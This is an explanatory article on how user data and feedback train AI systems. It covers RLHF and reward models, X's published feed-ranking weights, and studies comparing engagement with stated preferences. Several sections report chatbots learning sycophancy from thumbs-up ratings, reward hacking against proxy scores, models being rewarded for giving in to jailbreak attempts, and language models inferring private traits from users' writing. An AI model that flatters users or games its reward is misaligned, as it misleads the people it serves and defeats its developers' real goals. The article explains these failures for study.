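# User data and live user feedback as training signal for AI systems

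## How user data and user feedback become a training signal

Online services keep records of what people write and do on them. A social network stores posts, likes and how long someone spent on a video. A chatbot company stores conversations and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give the answers. AI developers use such records to train the models that rank feeds, answer questions and write code. Records used this way are a training signal, meaning data that guides how a learning system changes.

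Companies describe this use in broad terms. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company develops its models using public web pages, data from partner firms, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the EU's AI Act, puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI may also train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out. The summary gives no figure for the share of the training text that comes from users.

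### What people supply

Some of the training material from users is content, such as posts, comments, photographs and messages to a chatbot. Some is behaviour recorded as people use a service, such as clicks, viewing time or leaving a chat halfway. Some is deliberate judgement, such as voting, clicking thumbs up or down, or reporting a post.

Judgements are explicit feedback. Behaviour can serve as implicit feedback if a developer infers an opinion from it, for instance that someone who watched a video to the end liked it. The inference can be wrong, because the person may have left the phone playing on a table or found the video infuriating. Feed designers tend to group likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time together as engagement, which mixes explicit and implicit feedback. The content of a message can also be feedback. If someone replies to a chatbot with "I meant Celsius", the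 reply is evidence that the last answer wasn't what they wanted.

Economists make a related distinction between stated preference, which is what people say they want, and revealed preference, which is what an observer infers from their choices. The two can conflict within one person. For example, someone may tell a survey that she wants fewer angry posts and then open every angry post in her feed. It isn't obvious which to believe, because survey answers can reflect aspiration and clicks can reflect habit. A developer who trains on one of them favors it over the other, even if no one at the company made that choice deliberately.

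### One exchange, used in three ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. The chatbot answers "Six minutes, then straight into cold water", and the person presses thumbs-up.

A developer can treat the exchange as text to imitate. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, does this by training the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. After "Six", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave "minutes" 20%, the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model) so that it gives slightly more next time. The thumbs-up doesn't affect that step, so the model would have learned to imitate "Sixty minutes" just as readily if that had been the answer. Developers also use imitation in post-training, the later stages that shape how a pretrained model behaves. There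 they choose which exchanges are worth copying, and they may choose this one because of its thumbs-up.

A separate model can also be trained to predict the thumb. It reads the question and the answer and outputs the probability that the person will press thumbs-up. If it outputs 4% and the person does press it, the correct output was 100%, so training raises the estimate slightly. After enough exchanges, most of them without any thumb, the model learns what kinds of answer tend to get a thumbs-up. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained such predictors at Meta for the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried five signals: whether the user carries on within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback.

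The predictor's output can then be used as a reward to maximise. The chatbot writes new answers to the egg question, which nobody has rated. The predictor scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The original thumbs-up is one small influence on the predictor, which may score millions of answers that no person ever reads.

Rejection sampling falls between learning from scores and imitating text. The model writes several answers, a program keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold, and the model then learns to imitate that answer as it would any other text.

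### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The reward route first became practical for complicated tasks with feedback from paid contractors rather than users. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots to do things like a backflip, for which it is hard to write a scoring formula. They showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which was better. In some tasks, people found it easier to compare clips than to score them. Having a person judge every attempt would have cost far too much, so the researchers trained a model to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions as the robot's reward. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

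A reward model predicts how people would judge an output and expresses that prediction as a score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a range of prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which gave them a reasonable starting model.

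For each prompt, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two answers a person preferred.

To turn the pairs into scores, the team used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer A a score a and answer B a score b. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability that a person prefers A at:

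P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give about 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

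The reward model is trained to make these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Because the model gave B a lower probability, picking B changes the scores more, raising B's and lowering A's.

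The formula is a convenience, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states explicitly that using it does not imply that human values are a single number. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time, which is reasonably good given how often the contractors themselves disagreed. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, adds that preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

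The team then used the reward model to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the policy. The policy answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm updated the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The answers counted as on-policy data because the current version of the policy had written them.

One more ingredient holds the policy back. A frozen copy of the starting model computes how likely it would have been to write the same answer, and the training procedure subtracts a penalty that grows as the two models diverge:

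reward = score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The developer chooses β. If β is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a given answer, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(20), or about 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of drift. Drift matters because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the starting model's, so its scores are less reliable for very different text. Lambert notes that many developers have switched off the penalty when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

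The procedure worked well as judged by the contractors, who preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues specified that the standard was the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers.

### When ordinary users replace the annotators

Those contractors had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could guess wrong. A user knows what they wanted, and has acted on the answer or is about to. Users also cost nothing per judgement, and there are far more of them. Meta logs millions of interactions with its chatbots, from people using them for a mixture of purposes.

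In most of those interactions, users don't say whether the answer was good. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. Another 26.5% tried the same request again with some feedback, such as an added detail or a complaint. Silence is hard to interpret because a user who leaves may have received a perfect answer or given up. A service could ask every user for feedback, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, observe that this can be disruptive, so they looked for implicit feedback in chat logs instead.

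A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also carries less information than an annotator's choice, because the annotator compared two answers to the same question, while the user usually saw only one. Without a pair to put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the developer has to either train a model to predict whether a rating will be up or down, or construct a second answer for comparison.

Thumbs ratings also depend on when users give them and on the type of conversation. Nie and colleagues found that users often leave a chatbot's sensible clarifying question unrated and rate the final concrete answer instead. A predictor trained on those ratings favours long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and compliments, so the predictor can come to reward sycophancy, which is flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's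 interests. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs considerably between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognising the type without assessing the answer. Collecting more ratings would not fix these errors, because they are systematic and do not average out.

Some feedback is valid but reflects only one user's preferences. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is useful for answering this user but misleading as a guide to pasta recipes in general. The researchers used a language model to sort critical feedback from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

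Annotators also work under instructions, and OpenAI screened its contractors before they produced any training data. Users have not agreed to any such instructions. Jin and colleagues count jailbreak attempts, in which people try to get a model to break its safety rules, among the signals in ordinary chat data. A developer who rewards whatever satisfies the user will also reward the model for giving in to these attempts, unless something filters them out.

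### Why a higher score can mean a worse model

Nobody can write the real goal, such as "answers that help people", as a formula, so developers train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Lambert describes preference data as such a proxy. A reward model is a further step removed from the goal because it only estimates the preferences. Raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal is usually called *reward hacking*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

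An invented example shows how this can happen without anything looking wrong. A developer trains a chatbot to get more thumbs-up ratings, and the chatbot has three styles of answer. Sloppy answers solve the user's problem 50% of the time and get a thumbs-up 2% of the time. Clear answers solve it 80% of the time and get a thumbs-up 5% of the time. Flattering answers solve it 60% of the time and get a thumbs-up 8% of the time.

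| Stage of training | Sloppy | Clear | Flattering | Problems solved | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 39% | 1% | 62% | 3.2% |
| Middle | 10% | 80% | 10% | 75% | 5.0% |
| End | 0% | 10% | 90% | 62% | 7.7% |

At first, thumbs-up ratings and solved problems increase together, because the quickest way for the chatbot to earn more thumbs-ups is to make fewer careless mistakes. Later, it can earn more only by flattering users. It ends up solving no more problems than it did at the start, even though the last column improves steadily.

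Experiments have produced the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so that the researchers could measure the true goal at every step while training against an imperfect proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result as a gold score that rises roughly with the square root of the drift from the starting model and then declines. In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty let the proxy score climb higher for a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the gold score.

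A proxy reward can also fail to track the goal from the start of training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes legal reasoning models trained against a proxy that scored surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Surface features are easy to game, so this result is better evidence of how completely the two can diverge than of how often they do so in products.

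It does happen in products, however. Meta checks each new version of its character chatbots by measuring how often a reward model rates its answers above the previous version's. For version 12 this win rate reached 70.7% on user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Meta then ran an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to the old or new version. The number of people engaging barely changed, but the amount of engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and they use their thumbs-up predictor only to help select answers for imitation, never as a direct reward. The drop in engagement exposed the failure. Engagement was the project's main goal but is itself a proxy, so version 12 would have passed the A/B test if the emojis had kept people chatting for longer.

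## X's feed: predicting what each person will do next

Social networks were training models on engagement years before chatbot companies did. X's "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers, is unusually well documented because X has published much of its code. Twitter, as it was then called, released a first version in March 2023. In January 2026 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, released the code for a rebuilt feed, and added to the release in May and August. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the January code "redacted". It lacked, among other things, the weights that set how much each kind of reaction counts, which X did not publish until August.

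For each post X might show someone, a model predicts how likely that person is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. X multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The model resembles the thumbs-up predictor in the egg example, but it predicts many kinds of response instead of one. Users write the posts and the feed only has to sort them, so X doesn't need to train a second model to write high-scoring posts.

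Other platforms do much the same. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the 2023 version of X's algorithm as a standard engagement predictor. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how long someone will look at a post among the system's main predictions.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

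When someone opens the feed, a program named Home Mixer fetches their recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, mainly from two sources described in the README (introductory document) of xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. Phoenix Retrieval searches the whole network for other posts the person might engage with.

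That search relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent something. One network turns the person's details and history into an embedding, and a second network produces an embedding for every post. The system scores each post by multiplying its embedding by the person's, number by number, and adding up the products. Suppose a person's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a football post's is (0.8, 0.2) and a baking post's is (0.1, 0.9). The football post scores 0.74 and the baking post 0.18, so the search returns the football post. Real embeddings are much longer. A small demonstration model that xAI released in May uses 256 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for.

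Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and anything from accounts they have blocked or muted. The remaining posts go to the ranking model, which is also part of Phoenix. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and xAI adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model it had released openly. The ranking model takes in a person's history of actions and a candidate post, and outputs a probability for each thing the person might do with that post, whereas a language model predicts the next token.

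The 2023 system depended on hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand. One might be how many times someone liked an author's posts in the past month. xAI writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so the transformer has to find such patterns in the history.

The transformer scores each candidate post independently of the others in the batch, so its score can be reused. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which is why refreshing the feed immediately often brings back much the same posts. The ranking keeps 50 of the few thousand candidates. Safety checks remove some of those, and about 35 appear in the feed.

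### How many actions the model predicts, and what each is worth

Published counts of the predicted actions differ. The README in xAI's May release lists 15: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling (pausing on the post), following the author, pressing "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. People who read the code counted more. In the January release, codepointer, in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counted 14 positive and four negative actions, plus dwell time. In the May release, helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, counted 19 and nisalrenuja (2026) counted 22, perhaps because they treated variants of an action differently. The August code has about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and some of them are quantities, such as how many seconds someone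 will spend on a post. That is the current figure, and the README's list is best read as a summary.

The weights are better established, at least since August. Social Media Today, reporting an analysis by Business Insider, gives the same values as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* wherever the two overlap. The fullest table comes from the agency Foreground Digital, in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), and these are its main entries:

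| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
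| Reporting | −234 |

The 2023 weights followed a similar pattern. A like was worth 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to ernests' *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. A report counted for −369, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. An early analysis by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, gives a different figure for replies, with each worth 27 reposts. Twitter may have changed the figure, since Narayanan noted that it had already updated the file once within days of the release.

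In a hypothetical example of how the weights work, the model predicts that a person is more likely to like post A, but more likely to reply to or report post B.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Score with 2023 weights | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Score with August 2026 weights | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With the 2023 weights, post B's score is 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 − 0.0005 × 369, or about 0.51. Nearly all of it comes from the reply. Post B ranks higher even though the person is less than a third as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. With the 2026 weights, B still ranks higher, but by less, because X has cut the reply weight by more than half. If the chance of the person reporting B rose from 0.05% to just over 0.08%, A would rank higher.

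### Reading the weights correctly

The weights in X's formula apply to the predicted probability that a viewer will take each action, not to the number of likes or reports a post has already received. When the August weights came out, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison. These ratios are correct for predicted probabilities. If the model raises its estimate that one viewer will report a post by 0.01 percentage points, the post loses as much as it would gain from a 4.7-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance of a like. A thousand reports from strangers would not directly lower the post's score for someone else, although they could still affect it through later training or moderation.

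The weights depend partly on how often people do each thing, according to a comment in the code, so they don't directly show what X values. Hardly anyone copies a link, for example, so that probability is always small and needs a large multiplier to make any difference. For the same reason, X doesn't necessarily regard blocking someone as a milder complaint than muting them or pressing "not interested", even though blocking has a smaller penalty.

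Viewing time has the smallest weight above zero in the table, but it may matter more than that suggests. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula appeared to ignore viewing time. He argued that optimising for what people can't help looking at would spread trashy posts that they would never choose to share. The August formula does include viewing time, at 0.004 per second. A prediction of ten seconds' viewing therefore adds 0.04 to the score, nearly as much as the 0.05 that post A gets from its 10% chance of a like. This comparison is rough because the result also depends on how X scales the predictions.

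X then adjusts the total. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the person follows. It also lowers the scores of an author's posts after their highest-ranked one. The published settings multiply each later post's score by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k, where k is the number of that author's posts ranked above it, so the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. A further step holds back posts that are very similar to one another, giving up some score for variety. Engineers' judgement therefore still shapes the feed heavily, but they now apply it mostly by adjusting the model's outputs instead of designing its inputs.

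Even with the weights, outsiders can't reproduce anyone's feed. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists Phoenix's trained parameters and the method for building each person's action history among what X withheld. Some of this is hard to avoid because, as Narayanan points out, publishing models trained on people's behaviour could violate their privacy. He also argues that the data matter much more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

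### What the traces reveal about a person

Phoenix represents each person partly by their recent actions and partly by an embedding that persists between visits. Neither needs to contain a readable description of the person. Suppose someone lingers on posts about layoffs, opens two articles about severance pay and mutes an account that jokes about both. Phoenix will predict that they will linger on the next post about layoffs. They may be afraid of losing their job or may be an employment lawyer, but the prediction for that post is the same either way. The model can therefore exploit a person's fear without representing it as fear.

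Some of the inference is explicit, though. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* identifies a step in the code that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score to the guess.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the classic evidence that small traces reveal personal traits. The researchers compressed the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers into 100 numbers per person, then fitted simple statistical models to predict traits known from profiles and questionnaires. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model told them apart 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 95% for Black and white Americans, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 60% for whether someone's parents had separated before they turned 21. Few of the useful Likes were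 obviously related to the trait. For example, fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages that were explicitly about being gay.

Those percentages make the method look more precise than it would be in practice. Telling which of two people belongs to a group, when exactly one does, is easier than finding the members of a small minority in a whole population, where even a low error rate produces many false matches. A feed or an advertiser can still benefit from weak guesses because it makes so many of them, but a person who is wrongly matched has more reason to mind the error.

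Language models can make such inferences from ordinary writing without being trained on the trait. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as location, age and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched the researchers' labels with its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The writer might well think they had kept their location private. Models have become much more capable since.

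### The system learns only from what it shows

People can react only to posts that they see, and the feed determines most of what they see. So the model's past output shapes the data that X uses to train it.

The model learns only from the posts the feed shows, so its underestimates tend to last longer than its overestimates. For example, a woman might have a 5% chance of replying to any post about politics or woodworking. By chance she doesn't reply to the first few woodworking posts she sees, so the model estimates her reply rate at 2% for woodworking and 6% for politics, and the feed shows her politics. After a few hundred posts, the model has corrected the 6% to 5%. That is still higher than 2%, so the feed keeps showing her politics and the model gets no new data to correct its estimate for woodworking.

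Phoenix can partly overcome this by learning from people with similar histories, some of whom did see woodworking posts. Deliberate exploration also helps. In the August code, X can lift one post at a time to around 15th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. This gives unknown posts a chance, but it isn't designed to test whether a particular viewer has interests that the feed has missed. The code also includes a method that picks exploratory posts based partly on how uncertain their like rates are, but it is off by default.

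Anger can drive the loop too. When someone replies angrily to a post, the model learns that she replies to posts like it, and the feed shows her more of them. In an August 2026 post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply prediction was the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts written to provoke anger). He added that X had given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before. The change in the published code is smaller than "15x" suggests. For original posts by someone who follows the viewer back, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it four times as large.

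The effect can still be large. Post B in the example above would score about 0.90 from such a friend and 0.11 from a stranger. X has ranked friends' posts above strangers', including friends' posts that start arguments, but the model is as likely as before to predict angry replies and to raise a post's score for them. Bier says ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, though Engadget's reporter found that hard to reconcile with their own feed.

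The code doesn't show how strong these loops are. Narayanan gives the example of Twitter's paying subscribers. The 2023 code multiplied their scores by between two and four, but their reach might have grown by more or less than that, because each extra viewer could react and so change what the system did next. Measuring the actual effect requires an experiment. An experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), suggests that turning on the "For You" algorithm can shift people's political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persists after they return to a chronological feed. A plausible explanation is that people follow new accounts while the algorithm is on and keep seeing their posts after it is off.

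A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, suggests why the shift would be conservative even without political instructions in the code. It argues that populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and outrage, and that a model trained on reactions learns to promote whatever gets them.

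## Audits of X's feed: engagement compared with what people say they value

X ranks posts by how each person is likely to engage with them. The usual defence is that people's behaviour shows what they want. Replying is voluntary, so someone who keeps replying to posts about immigration presumably wants more of them. Several research groups have tested this by collecting people's feeds and asking them what they wanted to see, or what they cared about in general.

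### Asking people about each tweet

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before Twitter first published its code. A browser extension hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. This reverse-chronological timeline is a useful baseline because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows a lot of angry accounts, both timelines will contain a lot of anger, and any extra anger in the engagement-based timeline comes from the algorithm.

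Each participant then rated all of their tweets, about twenty, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the slant and said whether the author was hostile to the participant's political out-group (the side the participant didn't identify with). The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the most interesting of the 26 outcomes after seeing the results.

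The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied within the chronological timeline. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
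| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the out-group, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about that group. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that a platform keeps whichever version brings people back.

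The bottom row is the most direct test of whether engagement reveals what people want. Across all tweets, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the latest tweets, so engagement carries some information about what they want. For political tweets, they liked the algorithm's choices less than the latest tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so an engineer who looked only at usage would have had no reason to suspect that people liked the political tweets it chose less.

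The study has some limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats (56% against 43%) than Twitter users in a national survey. The researchers also measured feelings right after each tweet, and these may fade. Milli and colleagues point to a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of feed ranking on how people felt about the other party in general.

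### Ranking by the answers

The researchers used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement timeline.

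The feed ranked by stated preference also showed people less hostility, but mainly less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and people saw fewer tweets from that side. Ranking by stated preference may therefore strengthen in-group bias, because some of what people say they don't want to see is disagreement.

I'd expect this to depend on the details, and there is some evidence that it does.

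When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people saw no more of their own side than before. The pool also held only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote. A Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which Milli's team discuss, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Engagement ranking increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Perhaps people are, on reflection, uncomfortable with a racial preference but comfortable with a political one.

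### Comparing the feed with people's values

A Stanford-led team, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, asked X users about their values instead of about tweets. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), they recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. They measured the users' values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which lists 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism. A language model trained on human annotations labelled the values each post expressed.

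The researchers then looked at posts from accounts each person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This estimate covers only part of what the feed does, because the feed also shows posts from accounts the person didn't follow.

The study compared people's rankings of the 19 values with their feeds using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. People's own rankings had an average correlation of 0.302 with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with how strongly the algorithm promoted each value.

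Roughly, for two values chosen at random, the accounts a person follows express the one more important to that person more often in about 60% of cases, and the algorithm favours it in about 45%. The algorithm therefore tilts slightly against people's values, and it reflects them clearly less well than the accounts they chose to follow.

The negative correlation between users' values and the values the algorithm promoted comes mostly from Democrats, for whom it was −0.229, compared with −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication the figures were −0.199 and 0.037, which suggests little relationship either way for Republicans. The algorithm promoted values such as tradition, security and following rules, and demoted caring and concern for nature. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Compared with the chronological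 feed, "For You" showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content.

### The role of replies

According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's own finding is narrower. It gives these correlations between people's values and the values in posts they reacted to:

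| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Liking | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replying | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Replies were the only exception, presumably because people reply both to agree and to argue.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that angry replies are enough to shift the whole feed away from what users value. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. So even someone who mostly likes posts she agrees with could get caught in a loop where her angry replies bring her more posts that anger her. Democrats could be more exposed to this loop if they initially see more posts that clash with their values.

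The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers had 961 reactions from 149 people to posts with value labels. If 6.8% of those reactions were replies, the bottom row of the table is based on about 65 replies. The researchers did not test the effect of changing the reply weight. Epstein, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), called the study observational and declined to speculate about why Democrats fared worse. X has also changed the feed since 2024, including the weight on replies.

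### How young adults explain the gap

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked people aged 18 to 24 why they engage with posts they don't endorse. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with those sources more.

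The researchers interviewed only people with a gap, which they defined as engaging with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. Of the 38 people who otherwise qualified, 34 met this definition, but it was easy to meet. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so a person who gave a post one coin had not necessarily rejected it. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is.

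The 20 interviews are better evidence of how people think about it. One participant liked one conspiracy theory post and then got many more. Each person also built a feed from 15 posts for a fictional young activist, conservative or undecided voter. The researchers chose this task because people might be less tempted to make themselves look good when choosing for someone else. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly shuffled feeds did.

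Most participants put balance and accuracy ahead of entertainment, and their feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did. This seems to conflict with the in-group bias that Milli and colleagues found, but these participants were choosing what a stranger ought to read, not what they wanted to read themselves, and the researchers had deliberately balanced the 15 posts. Two participants wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know the news sources well and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts.

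### A feed ranked by values

Many of the researchers behind the Stanford audit have also built an alternative to X's ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1. The program then ranks posts by their weighted totals, as X does, but the user chooses the weights, and they apply to the values a post expresses rather than to predictions of what the user will do.

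For example, someone might give caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A nurse's post praising her colleagues, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, would score 5 + 1 = 6. A founder's post about crushing a rival, rated 6 for achievement and 4 for power, would score 3 − 4 = −1.

The model's labels are reasonably good, judged by how closely people agree with one another. On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, the model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while individual annotators' scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

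The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-question survey of their values. They then saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and chose which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised caring in 89.7% of trials, but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

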